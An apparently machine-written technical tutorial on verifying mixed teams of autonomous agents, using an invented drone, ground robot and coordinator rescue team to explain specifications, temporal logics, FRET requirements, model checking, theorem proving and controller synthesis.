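# Verifying mixed teams of autonomous agents, from single controllers to learned components

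## What is verified when the system is a mixed team

A mixed team of autonomous agents is a group of machines or programs that work towards a common goal but differ in physical form, task or how they make decisions. Engineers build such teams for search and rescue, moving goods, planetary exploration and inspecting places too dangerous for people. Verifying a team means gathering evidence, by proof, testing or monitoring, that it meets a stated specification. The field draws on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software), control engineering and machine learning.

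In this field, an agent is a system that senses, chooses actions towards goals and acts without step-by-step human direction. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the international engineering body IEEE, distinguishes autonomy from automation by the system's surroundings. It counts an assembly-line robot as automated, even if the robot works alone and intelligently, because its surroundings are so tightly controlled that engineers can predict every decision it makes. An autonomous system has a goal and works out how to reach it in conditions that nobody could list in advance. On this definition, a fairly simple controller can be hard to verify if its surroundings are unpredictable enough.

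### A constructed rescue team

In an invented example that illustrates the terms, a drone, a ground robot and a coordinator search a damaged district for survivors. The drone and the ground robot share one landing pad. All numbers in the example are illustrative.

| Member | States in its model | What it does | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3 modes × 11 battery levels × 4 distances from the pad = 132 | Flies over sectors and photographs them | A mode controller, plus a neural network that detects people in the pictures |
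| Ground robot | 24 | Drives to survivors | An explicit program of beliefs and plans |
| Coordinator | 8 | Assigns search sectors | A small state machine |

A state is a complete snapshot of everything the model records. The drone is searching, returning or charging, its battery is at one of eleven levels from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and its distance from the pad is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Some of the 132 combinations, such as charging at distance 3, should never occur, and a verifier must establish whether they can. The ground robot's program stores beliefs, such as "sector 4 is clear", and selects a library plan whose conditions match them.

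The 132 states do not include the camera image. Even a 64 by 64 pixel grey image with 256 shades has 256^4096 possible values, roughly 10^9864, which is too many to add to the table as states. The usual solution is to include only the detector's output in the model, as a single signal ("person" or "no person"), and to study separately how reliable that signal is.

### Specification, model and environment

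A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do. The *Standard for System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (IEEE, 2024) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a product conforms to its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. If the specification requires the drone to photograph every sector within thirty minutes, the drone could always meet that requirement while flying at night with a camera that records only black images. Verification would succeed even though the specification was wrong. Some workplaces use the two words interchangeably, so a claim that a product has "passed validation" may mean only that it conforms to its requirements.

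The rescue team is also a reactive system, which means it keeps responding to inputs. A verifier must therefore check its whole sequence of behaviour, whereas for a calculator it would only need to check the final answer. Each action changes what the agent senses next, so the agent and its environment form a closed loop. Most interesting properties describe this loop rather than the agent alone.

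Leahy and colleagues describe several ways to gather evidence that a system meets its requirements. Sometimes engineers can prove that the system itself meets a requirement. More often they build a model, a simplified description that keeps the features relevant to the requirement, and prove that the model meets it. They can also run many tests in a simulator, which is useful when a real-world failure would do harm. Results from a model or simulator apply to the real system only to the extent that the simplification kept the relevant features.

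The environment is everything outside the system that the system senses or affects, such as wind, rubble, survivors and bystanders. The boundary between system and environment depends on what is being verified. For someone verifying only the drone, the ground robot is part of the environment, and the drone's proof will contain an explicit or implicit assumption about the ground robot's behaviour.

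*Verse* (2026) presents a framework for modelling scenarios with several agents that mix discrete decisions and continuous motion, and lists three obstacles to realistic verification. One is making agents interact through sensors, without full access to each other's states, when it is easier to give every agent the exact position of every other. The other two are writing an agent's decisions independently of any one map while still enforcing that map's constraints, and keeping the analysis feasible as the number of agents and modes grows.

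### Properties and methods

Verifiers divide properties into safety and liveness because the two need different kinds of proof. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the drone is never in the air with an empty battery. A violation occurs at a definite moment, so a finite record of events can show it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every sector being searched. No finite record can refute this, because the search might still happen later. Verifiers usually prove safety by finding a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and liveness by finding a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of unsearched sectors. Many requirements combine the two. "The drone stays powered until it docks" requires that the battery does not run out before docking (safety)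 and that the drone eventually docks (liveness).

A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, so a useless system can meet a specification made only of safety properties. This is true of software, but some machines, such as a drone at forty metres, are unsafe when they do nothing. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a 2024 workshop of thirty specialists, uses the term "passive safety" for the ability to stay safe while taking no action, as a parked ground robot does.

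A verification method is sound if every property it declares verified really holds, and complete if it can confirm every property that holds. For example, a tool might compute where the drone could be in the next ten seconds, given gusts up to some limit. Exact computation is often too hard, so the tool returns an over-approximation, a set that contains every position the drone could reach and possibly some it couldn't. If a mast lies outside the set, the drone cannot hit it in that time, so the method is sound for that claim. If the mast lies inside, the drone may still be unable to reach it, but the tool cannot confirm this, so the method is incomplete. Testing raises no false alarms, since a crash in a field test is a real crash, but even a thousand flights without a crash don't prove that the next one will be safe. A method that is both sound and complete doesn't always exist, because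 no algorithm can settle every question in general for teams that any number of agents may join while the system runs.

Soundness, moreover, is relative to the model. If real gusts exceed the limit, a correct proof says nothing about the mast.

### Three senses of "heterogeneous"

In the robotics literature, "heterogeneous" usually refers to capabilities. *LLM-HBT* (2025), which describes a method that uses a language model to build robots' task plans, gives each robot $r_i$ a set $A_i$ of basic actions, such as taking off or grabbing. The team is heterogeneous when $A_i \neq A_j$ for different robots. A task that needs the actions $A_\tau$ suits a robot if $A_\tau \subseteq A_i$. Photographing a roof requires taking off, so the ground robot cannot do it. If a coordinator assigns it the job, a verifier can catch the error by comparing the two sets. Differing capabilities also make verification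 harder. In a team of identical robots, a result about one often holds for all of them, but a verifier can't rely on this for a drone and a ground robot.

Members may also differ in decision mechanism, whether or not they differ in capability. Two drones of the same make have similar capabilities, but one may follow hand-written rules and the other a trained network. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes decisions coded in advance, decisions that emerge from feedback with the environment, and decisions that a system makes in line with its own internal goals as the context changes. The workshop report makes a coarser distinction between symbolic mechanisms, which are often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned ones, which typically scale better. A single machine can use both kinds, as the rescue drone does.

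The members of a mixed team also need different verification techniques. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) tabulates the techniques that researchers had used on various robots. For a rescue scenario from the RoboCup competition, one group used model checking, which automatically explores a program's possible runs, on a program built from beliefs and plans. Another group computed reachable positions for two self-driving vehicles threatened by a wrong-way driver on a three-lane road. Work on foraging robot swarms used models with probabilities, and work on surgical robots used machine-assisted proof in a logic for continuous motion.

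These techniques give different types of answers, so we cannot simply join them with a logical "and". Model checking the coordinator's 8 states gives a single yes or no that covers every run of the model. Analysing a neural detector may give a guarantee for pictures close to a given picture. A swarm model gives a probability.

### Verdicts on members and a verdict on the team

Suppose verifiers have established three facts about the rescue team. When its battery is low, the drone flies home and lands before the battery runs out, provided the pad is free when it arrives. The ground robot leaves the pad as soon as it receives a new sector. The coordinator never sends the ground robot into a sector the drone has not photographed.

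Each of these looks sensible. Now let the ground robot stand on the pad, having searched every sector photographed so far, while the drone comes home with a low battery. The drone hovers and waits for the pad. The ground robot waits for a sector. The coordinator has no sector to assign, because the next one lacks a photograph and only the drone could take it. Nothing moves until the battery is empty and the drone falls. No member has broken its specification. The drone's guarantee came with a condition, and its two colleagues made that condition false while behaving exactly as specified. (A contract, which pairs what a component may assume with what it must then guarantee, brings such conditions into the open.)

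Some requirements cannot be expressed in a model of a single member. "At most one vehicle stands on the pad" involves two vehicles' positions, and the drone's 132 states record only one of them. Errors also spread from one member to another. If the detector misses a survivor, the coordinator marks the sector as empty, and the ground robot, reasoning correctly from a false belief, never goes there.

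The direct remedy is to examine the team as one system, but the number of possible states then multiplies. The members have 132 + 24 + 8 = 164 states separately and up to 132 × 24 × 8 = 25,344 together. A computer handles that easily, but a second drone of the same kind would bring the figure to over three million. The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) identifies this growth as the main challenge for teams in the related task of constructing controllers from specifications, where the computation is already heavy for one robot and rises rapidly with the number of robots and their interactions.

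Recent systems tend to check either individual robots or the mission as a whole. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a four-legged robot, the Go2, shares what it perceives with SVEA, a small vehicle without a camera, and language models do part of the reasoning. Every command to SVEA must pass a check, independent of the Go2, against SVEA's own motion, constraints and reachable positions. This does not by itself reveal whether two robots have claimed the same charger. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes software that checks the mission, including whether robots can do their assigned work, have energy left and avoid claiming the same resource at once. It leaves collision avoidance to each robot's own perception, planning and control modules, and assumes that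 these modules report conservatively. If a robot misreports its battery level, a mission check of this sort uses the wrong value.

### Why specialists reject a single technique

Mousavi and colleagues describe the Verifiability Node, a British research programme that began in November 2020 within a £33 million group of projects on trustworthy autonomous systems. They argue that different verification techniques apply to pre-coded, adaptive and goal-driven systems because these systems make decisions differently. The consortium considers a single universal modelling language, tool or technique neither feasible nor desirable. It wants a collection of techniques that corroborate each other, with a common mathematical basis to justify combining them. The long-term vision is a "verified autonomy store" that would supply developers with components together with their models, properties and evidence,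 and would re-verify components after updates. By 2022 the programme had produced, among other results, a first generation of specification languages and a composition of several models for a robot that helps people dress, but the unifying framework was still a goal.

Leahy and colleagues start from two difficulties that autonomy brings. One is uncertainty, above all about conditions that no designer anticipated. The other is context, meaning the legal, ethical and social circumstances that help to determine whether a decision was right. From these they derive challenges in five areas:

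- Requirements. "Fewer than one accident per million hours" is clear, but to measure it directly one would have to field the unverified system for a very long time. Engineers must break it down into requirements on parts, and then show that the breakdown is correct and complete.
- Semantics. "Stop ten feet from a pedestrian" involves a sensor signal, a decision and a braking action, each described in its own terms. Checking any one may be feasible; crossing between them is hard.
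- Operating envelopes. A monitor can detect that a vehicle brakes less sharply than it should. It cannot settle whether the vehicle should then brake earlier, avoid certain conditions or stop altogether.
- New techniques, for planners, for software that diagnoses faults, and for the internal models on which both rely.
- Audiences. Regulators, insurers, users and bystanders need the evidence in different forms.

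The working group says heterogeneous approaches "may well be needed", a milder claim than the consortium's. It deliberately set aside the verification of AI components as a somewhat separate matter, so its list is incomplete for a team with a neural detector. The *Proceedings of the IEEE* accepted the paper in January 2026 under a new title, *Open-world verification*.

This agreement carries less weight than the number of documents suggests, because Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, two British specialists in verifying agents, co-wrote the 2019 survey, the 2022 article and the 2024 challenges, and both attended the workshop. The documents are also mostly reasoned opinion, though there is some experimental support. The workshop report describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris, for which engineers formalised 20 requirements, proved some properties from the design and monitored others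 during operation. Trials on a physical testbed exposed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. Even so, according to the same report, preserving system-level properties when different kinds of components are combined is a largely unsolved problem.

### The order of work

In *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) reported in June that P2817, IEEE's draft guide to verifying autonomous systems, was nearing completion after six years. In *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems*, Arab, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) say the guide helps developers adapt the verification process to their needs and resources, and explain why full verification is hard to achieve. IEEE says the guide covers both components and whole systems.

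A workable order for verifying a mixed team begins with the requirements, because every later result is judged against them. Members that follow explicit rules come next, since their models are often small enough to check exhaustively. Learned components need separate treatment, first on their own and then in a closed loop with their environment. The verifier then examines how the members interact, which would reveal the dispute over the pad. Next comes composition, which seeks to derive a guarantee for the team from guarantees for its members without building all 25,344 joint states. Tests in simulation and in the field then check the assumptions behind the proofs. During operation, monitors compare behaviour with the specification, and if the detector is retrained, results that depended on the old one must be re-examined. Finally, someone must judge whether the evidence, set out in a structured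 argument called an assurance case, makes the team acceptable for its stated use.

Most projects will go through these stages more than once. If the gusts in a field trial are stronger than the drone's model allows, the verifiers have to go back to the model, and perhaps to the requirement for what weather the team should fly in.

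## Writing requirements for the team and for each member

Suppose a rescue service asks for the team in one sentence: "Search the district within half an hour, reach anyone who needs help, and don't lose a vehicle." Nobody can check a model against that sentence as it stands. Engineers first have to decide what would count as a violation, and then which member could cause it. For a district of six sectors the result might look like this (all numbers are illustrative):

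| Team | Drone | Ground robot | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has photographs of all six sectors within 30 minutes | Photographs an assigned sector within 4 minutes; makes one charging stop of at most 5 minutes | – | Assigns each sector within 10 seconds |
| Reaches every person the drone detects | Reports the position of each detection | Drives to each position it receives | Passes each reported position to the ground robot |
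| Loses no vehicle | Lands before its battery is empty | Avoids slopes above 20 degrees | Assigns no sector beyond the drone's remaining range |

The requirements for the photographs form a time budget of exactly 30 minutes, made up of six flights of 4 minutes, one charging stop of 5 minutes and six assignments of 10 seconds. This assumes that the drone finds the charging pad free, which no entry in the table guarantees. The table also weakens "anyone who needs help" to "every person the drone detects", and the engineers should ask the rescue service whether that is acceptable.

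Much of the work of writing requirements is replacing vague words with precise ones. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, rewrote 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress, using FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into logical formulas. They ended with 117 distinct requirements, since some sentences contained several demands and others repeated a demand in different words. "Timely" became "within 5 ticks" of the model's clock in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another. These figures came from the laboratory experience of a specialist in the dressing robot, who spent about ten hours with the team over ten weeks. Formal notation makes such numbers explicit, but it can't show that 30 seconds is soon enough.

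### Formulas about order in time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard notation for requirements on reactive systems. It treats a run of the system as an endless sequence of states, and each state has a label listing the basic propositions that are true in it, such as *docked* or *low* (the drone's battery is low). Three operators connect a state to later ones:

- $\Box p$, "always $p$": $p$ holds now and in every later state.
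- $\Diamond p$, "eventually $p$": $p$ holds now or in some later state.
- $p\ \mathcal{U}\ q$, "$p$ until $q$": $q$ holds now or later, and $p$ holds in every state before that.

A safety requirement for the rescue team is that the two vehicles never stand on the pad together:

$$\Box\,\neg(\mathit{dronePad} \wedge \mathit{robotPad})$$

A liveness requirement is that the drone eventually photographs every sector:

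$$\Diamond\mathit{photo}_1 \wedge \Diamond\mathit{photo}_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \Diamond\mathit{photo}_6$$

"Whenever the battery is low, the drone stays powered until it docks" becomes $\Box(\mathit{low} \rightarrow (\mathit{powered}\ \mathcal{U}\ \mathit{docked}))$.

Even specialists make mistakes in this notation. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must stay out of the conference room while the room is busy. It writes the condition as $\Box C_{\mathrm{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C$. By the usual rules of precedence, this means "if the room is busy for ever, the robot is not in it now", which is much weaker than the intended $\Box(C_{\mathrm{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C)$.

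### Quantities, chances, knowledge and ability

LTL has no clock and no numbers, so a drone that photographs the last sector next year satisfies the liveness formula. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both. Its basic propositions compare a real-valued function of the state with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals. "For the first thirty minutes the drone stays at least 5 metres from the mast" becomes, with time in seconds and distance $d$ in metres,

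$$\Box_{[0,1800]}\,(d \geq 5)$$

STL also defines robustness, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. If a drone must keep at least 5 metres of clearance, a closest approach of 7 metres gives a robustness of 2, and a closest approach of 4 metres gives −1. Testers can use robustness to find near misses. When a requirement joins several conditions with "and", its robustness is the smallest of their individual robustness values, so engineers must choose scales that make 2 metres of clearance comparable with 3 percent of battery.

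Some requirements can hold only with a certain probability. "Whenever a person is in view, the drone reports them within ten seconds with probability at least 0.9" needs a probabilistic temporal logic:

$$\Box(\mathit{person} \rightarrow P_{\geq 0.9}[\Diamond_{\leq 10}\,\mathit{reported}])$$

A requirement's meaning depends on which part of it the probability bound covers. Suppose a person comes into view on only 5 percent of flights. If the bound covers the whole requirement, as in $P_{\geq 0.9}[\Box(\mathit{person} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\leq 10}\,\mathit{reported})]$, a drone that never reports anyone still passes, because 95 percent of flights contain nobody to report. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) cite this danger in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* as one reason FRET attaches the probability to the response and its timing.

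For claims about what agents know and what they can achieve, Kouvaros (2023), in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, points to temporal-epistemic logic and alternating-time temporal logic. In epistemic logic, $K_i\,p$ means that agent $i$ knows $p$: $p$ is true in every state that $i$ cannot tell apart from the actual one. "The coordinator sends the ground robot into sector 4 only when it knows that the drone has photographed it" becomes

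$$\Box(\mathit{send}_4 \rightarrow K_{\mathit{coord}}\,\mathit{photo}_4)$$

If the drone takes the photograph but the radio loses its message, the coordinator has the same information as if there were no photograph, so it doesn't know that one was taken. If it sends the robot anyway, it satisfies the plain formula $\Box(\mathit{send}_4 \rightarrow \mathit{photo}_4)$ by luck but violates the formula about knowledge. To use formulas about knowledge, a verifier has to specify which states each member can't tell apart, and this forces the team's designers to be exact about messages and sensors.

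Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses what a coalition can bring about. The formula $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\,p$ means that the members of $A$ have a joint strategy that makes $p$ true whatever everyone else does. "The drone and the ground robot can together ensure that the drone docks" becomes

$$\langle\langle \mathit{drone}, \mathit{robot}\rangle\rangle\,\Diamond\,\mathit{docked}$$

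If the model allows the ground robot to leave the pad without an order, this formula can be true while $\langle\langle \mathit{drone}\rangle\rangle\,\Diamond\,\mathit{docked}$ is false, since the drone cannot move a robot that stays on the pad. But a strategy can exist without the members' programs following it. In the deadlock over the pad, the robot could have driven away, but its program made it wait for a sector. An ATL formula is therefore most useful during design, when engineers want to know whether any program for these members could work.

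It makes sense to use the simplest logic that can express the requirement, because more people can read it and checking formulas in more expressive logics often takes more computation.

### Specifying what a camera should recognise

All these formulas rely on basic propositions that someone has already defined. An engineer can define *docked* with a rule about position and speed, but *person* is hard to define. A formula over pixels would have to pick out, from all possible images, exactly those that show a person, including someone half buried in rubble or covered in dust. If anyone could write that rule, the drone could run it and wouldn't need a trained network. The requirement $\Box(\mathit{detected} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{reported})$ is easy to state because *detected* is the network's output, but connecting *detected* to *person* is difficult.

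One substitute is local robustness (unrelated to robustness in STL). For a given picture $x$ and a detector $f$, it requires that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{whenever}\quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon,$$

so the output must stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This is exact, and tools can sometimes prove it. However, it doesn't mention people. A detector that answers "no person" to every picture is perfectly robust. The condition also covers only small changes around chosen pictures, whereas rescue pictures differ in smoke, light and viewpoint. Kouvaros listed robustness to such "semantic" changes among the specifications that verification still had to address.

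Another substitute is to have people define the concept by labelling examples. The requirement then limits how often the detector may disagree with the labels. If the detector misses nobody in 300 independently drawn pictures of people, we can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate on pictures of that kind is below about 1 percent. A result from daylight pictures doesn't carry over to night, and 300 successive frames from one flight are far from independent. A written threshold can also still be unsafe. In the dressing study, Chakraborty and colleagues interpreted detecting potential collisions with "a high level of accuracy" as detecting them with probability at least 0.9, which permits the robot to miss up to one in ten.

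Engineers can also work backwards from the mission to find how much error the rest of the agent can tolerate. Suppose the team may overlook a survivor with probability at most 0.001, and the drone photographs every spot from three angles. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 0.1 per picture would be enough, since $0.1^3 = 0.001$. But a survivor under a grey tarpaulin may be hard to see from every angle. In the worst case the extra pictures add nothing, and the detector needs a miss rate of 0.001. The calculation is simpler for measured quantities. If the drone must stay at least 5 metres from the mast and its position estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres, it can plan to stay at least 7 metres away.

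This tolerable error is the best starting point because it is the only one of these requirements that comes from the team's purpose. Engineers still need labelled pictures to show that a detector meets it, and a robustness proof can add evidence about small disturbances such as sensor noise.

### FRET and the debris-removal arm

Few engineers want to write temporal logic by hand, so FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, generates formulas from sentences with fixed slots. A requirement for the rescue team might read "Upon low_battery Drone shall within 2 minutes satisfy docked". This has a condition, a component, a timing and a response; writers can also add a scope, such as "in search mode", and a probability. "Upon" triggers the response when the condition becomes true, while "whenever" triggers it at every moment the condition holds. If the drone docks and takes off again with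 its battery still low, only the "whenever" version requires it to dock again. Mavridou and colleagues added "whenever" and the probability slot, which raised the number of sentence templates from 160 to 560.

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical example of such requirements, for a robotic arm that captures space debris. The arm must find a good place to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, close its gripper there and pull the motor closer. The software was almost complete when the researchers began their work. They started with two requirements for the whole system, that the arm must grasp the target and draw it closer, and that it must not collide with the target. They derived a list of 20 requirements from these two and assigned most of them to individual parts, such as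 the camera, the grasp-finding software and the gripper.

The engineers translated the image-filtering and grasp-finding software from Python into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved five requirements. Monitors checked eight requirements, including one of those five, by reading the log files after each run. Three other requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. For these, the engineers placed the camera at the right distance by hand, gave the target no initial motion, and judged the arm's path by eye. The remaining five also had neither, but related requirements above or below them in the hierarchy had a proof or a monitor.

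One filtering step in the Dafny model could in principle discard every point in the camera's image, but a later requirement forbids an empty image. The researchers made the model return the original image in that case, and the proof then succeeded. The proofs concern the model, so this one applies to the robot only if the Python code also returns the original image in that case.

In simulation the arm met its requirements. On the physical testbed, the monitors reported two violations:

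- The gripper had to apply 180 newtons, but this was also its maximum force, and the hardware couldn't always reach it. The researchers changed the requirement to 100–180 newtons.
- The arm had to pull the target at least 0.3 metres, but its built-in safety mode enforced a shorter pull. They lowered the limit to 0.2.

The paper's list of requirements gives the pulling distance in metres, but its discussion uses centimetres. The FRET version has numbers without units, so no check on the formula could catch the discrepancy. To test the monitors, Farrell and colleagues set the grip to 40 newtons. The target slipped out, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both flagged the fault.

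Both repairs relaxed the requirement to fit the machine. That is reasonable if the original figure was arbitrary, as a required force equal to the gripper's maximum appears to be. Validation is needed to determine whether 100 newtons is enough to hold a rocket stage in orbit, and tests on a laboratory arm can only partly establish that.

The list is also easy to misread. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) notes that FRET interprets a requirement with no timing word as "eventually", and 17 of the 20 debris requirements have none. Taken literally, the camera requirement means only that the camera must be at least half a metre from the target at some moment. The monitors that the 2022 paper spells out use "always", so they were stricter than the written requirements behind them. Adding "always" to every requirement would not solve the problem. One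 requirement is that the gripper's contact point shall always equal the best grasping point, which would require the gripper to be touching the target from the start.

### Assumptions and faulty specifications

One of the 20 requirements is that the target shall be motionless before the arm touches it. This is an assumption about the environment, because the target is a dead rocket motor that engineers cannot program. The assumption held on the testbed because nobody set the target moving. The researchers acknowledge that a deployed system would need a way to determine whether the target was still.

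A specification should list assumptions separately from guarantees, as a contract does. For the rescue drone, one assumption might be that gusts stay below 12 metres per second. The specification should also record who is responsible for each assumption and what observation would show that it had failed.

Four faults can make a specification worthless even when every formula is grammatical. One is vacuous truth, where a requirement holds for a reason unrelated to good behaviour. The debris list requires the grasp-finding software to generate "several candidate grasping points", but the formal version only requires the length of the list of grasps to be at least zero. Every list satisfies that, including an empty one. A vacuous requirement still passes after someone deliberately breaks the behaviour it describes. For an "if … then" requirement, a verifier should also check that the "if" part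 can occur, because an assumption that can never be true makes everything after it pass.

Requirements contradict each other when no run satisfies them all. Suppose one engineer, worried about collisions, requires the drone to stay on the pad until the ground robot has visited every sector. Another forbids the ground robot to enter any sector before the drone has photographed it. Each requirement sounds cautious, but the drone can't photograph the sectors from the pad. A tool that searches for a run satisfying both requirements will find none, which reveals the contradiction.

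A requirement is unrealisable when acceptable runs exist but the environment can always prevent them. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis et al., 2021) describes a check for this in FRET, which tests whether any implementation could comply whatever inputs the environment supplies. "The drone docks within two minutes of a low-battery warning" fails the check if the ground robot, which counts as environment for the drone, may stay on the pad indefinitely. The failure shows up as a pattern of inputs under which no possible drone could comply. Engineers can add an assumption that the pad is free, but then someone else has to make it true.

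That leads to team goals that no member is responsible for. The problem shows up in runs where every member meets its own requirements but the team still fails, as in the deadlock over the pad. A hierarchy of requirements can hide this gap. FRET lets users mark one requirement as the parent of another, but Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues point out that the tool does not check whether the two are related, let alone whether the children together guarantee the parent.

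The rescue team has no requirement that any member keep the pad free for the drone. The ground robot is the natural one to have it, and could be required to leave the pad within 30 seconds of a low-battery warning. The drone might then have to wait 30 seconds before it can land, and the time budget is already full. The engineers will have to shorten something else or ask the rescue service to allow more than half an hour.

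## Verifying controllers and agents that follow explicit rules

The drone's mode controller, the ground robot's plans and the coordinator's state machine all consist of written rules. Model checking can automatically work out every behaviour those rules allow and compare each one with the specification.

### How model checking works

A model checker takes a finite model and a property, and either confirms that every run of the model satisfies the property or returns a run that violates it. The drone's battery rule is small enough to check by hand (all its numbers are illustrative).

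The battery holds ten units. Each step of flight uses one unit and changes the drone's distance from the pad by at most one. The drone is never more than three steps from the pad. On the pad it charges one unit at a time and leaves when full. The rule to be checked is "return at 3 units". The drone must never be *stranded*, meaning away from the pad with an empty battery. A drone that uses its last unit to reach the pad counts as landed.

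For a property in linear temporal logic, the standard procedure has five steps:

1. Build a transition system, which consists of states, one or more starting states, and arrows showing which state can follow which. Where the rules leave a choice open, a state has several arrows. A searching drone at distance 1 may move to distance 0, 1 or 2. In still air, starting from a full charge, the drone can reach 43 of its 132 states (counting landing as a separate move that costs nothing). None of the 43 has the drone charging away from the pad, so that worry is settled.
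2. Negate the property and turn the negation into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run state by state and accepts exactly the runs that violate the property. The negation of $\Box\neg\mathit{stranded}$ is $\Diamond\mathit{stranded}$. Its automaton has two states, "nothing wrong yet" and "violated". It moves to "violated" when it reads a stranded state, and stays there.
3. Form the product of the two. Each product state pairs a state of the drone with a state of the automaton, and the two move together. Here the product has at most 43 × 2 = 86 states.
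4. Search the product for an accepting run, one that passes through an accepting state of the automaton (here "violated") infinitely often. Because the product is finite, the tool only needs to find a reachable loop that contains such a state.
5. If the search finds an accepting run, report the drone's part of it as a counterexample. If the search covers the whole product and finds none, every run of the model satisfies the property.

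The reason for negating the property is that a single bad run settles the matter, whereas there are infinitely many good runs to inspect.

The loop in step 4 is trivial for a safety property, since the automaton never leaves "violated", but it matters for a liveness property, such as the drone eventually reaching distance 3. For this property, the tool finds a violation in which the drone takes off, hovers over the pad until its battery falls to 3, lands, recharges and repeats this forever. The real drone probably wouldn't do this, but the model allows it because the rules don't specify where a searching drone flies. The engineers can add the route planner to the model or state an assumption that the drone doesn't hover over the pad forever.

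### The battery rule and its assumptions

The rule passes in still air. In the worst case, the drone is at distance 3 when its battery falls to 3, and it reaches the pad with the battery at 0.

We now allow the wind to cancel at most one step on each return flight. A cancelled step uses a unit of battery but leaves the drone where it is. The model needs one more yes-or-no variable to record whether the wind has cancelled a step. The search then finds a run that strands the drone. The table shows the end of that run, with states written as (distance, battery).

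| Step | Return at 3, still air | Return at 3, one wasted step | Return at 4, one wasted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3,3) | (3,3) | (3,4) |
| 1 | (2,2) | (2,2) | (2,3) |
| 2 | (1,1) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
| 3 | (0,0), landed | (1,0), stranded | (1,1) |
| 4 | | | (0,0), landed |

Returning at 4 units fixes the rule. The new model has 48 reachable states, and the drone isn't stranded in any of them. But the fix works only if the drone wastes at most one step. If it wastes two, it can go through (3,4), (3,3), (3,2) and (2,1) and end up stranded at (1,0).

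In general, if the wind can waste $w$ steps, the drone must turn back with at least $3 + w$ units left. A larger reserve shortens the search. A drone that flies straight out to distance 3 arrives with seven units, so if it turns back at $T$ units, it has $7 - T$ steps to search there, which is four steps for $T = 3$ and three for $T = 4$. A rule that tolerates four wasted steps makes the drone turn back at 7 units, so it would be safe but would never photograph the furthest sector.

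The tool found the fault only after someone had thought to add wind to the model. It is easier to miss the assumption that a drone that reaches the pad can always land, which holds here because the model contains no ground robot that could be standing there. Suppose we add a robot that can stay on the pad for any length of time, and a drone that finds the pad occupied hovers, using one unit per step. The drone then goes through (3,4), (2,3), (1,2), (0,1) and (0,0), and it is still in the air in the last state, which no threshold can prevent.

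Suppose instead that the ground robot must leave the pad within $k$ steps of the drone's low-battery warning, which the drone sends as it turns back. The drone needs at most $3 + w$ steps to arrive, and the pad is free after at most $k$ steps. Both periods start when the drone turns back, so it must do so with at least $\max(3 + w, k)$ units left. With one wasted step and $k$ no greater than 4, turning back with 4 units is still enough.

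Engineers should therefore state the result with its conditions: the drone is never stranded if the wind wastes at most one step per return and the pad is free on arrival. A model checker cannot discover a condition that depends on something the model has no variable for. Engineers can look for such conditions by asking, for each arrow in the model, what must be true in the world for it to happen. For example, the drone can go from "arrived" to "charging" only if the pad is empty, the charger works and the drone has landed upright.

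### Proving the rule and deriving it

Theorem proving establishes a property by logical deduction, without listing states. For the battery rule, let $d$ be the distance, $b$ the battery level and $r$ the number of steps that the wind may still waste. The claim is that throughout the return flight

$$b \geq d + r.$$

The inequality holds at the start if the drone turns back at $3 + w$ units, since $d$ is at most 3 and $r$ is at most $w$. A normal step lowers both $b$ and $d$ by one, and a wasted step lowers both $b$ and $r$ by one, so the inequality still holds after either step. If the battery is empty, $d + r$ can't be more than 0, so the drone is on the pad.

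These few lines cover batteries and distances of every size, provided we replace 3 by the greatest distance, while the model checker covered one battery, one district and one limit on the wind. However, somebody had to think of the inequality. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) write that theorem proving usually needs an expert and is only partly automatic, while model checking runs by itself but can use a lot of time and memory. They chose model checking because they wanted automatic answers about practical programs.

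Synthesis instead constructs a controller from the specification. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem for digital circuits in 1962. One way to solve it is to treat the drone and the wind as opponents in a game. The algorithm first marks the stranded states as lost. It then marks every state from which the wind can force the drone into a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. If the wind can still waste one step, the unmarked states away from the pad are those with $b \geq d + 1$. The controller may make any move that keeps the drone in an unmarked state even if the wind wastes that move.

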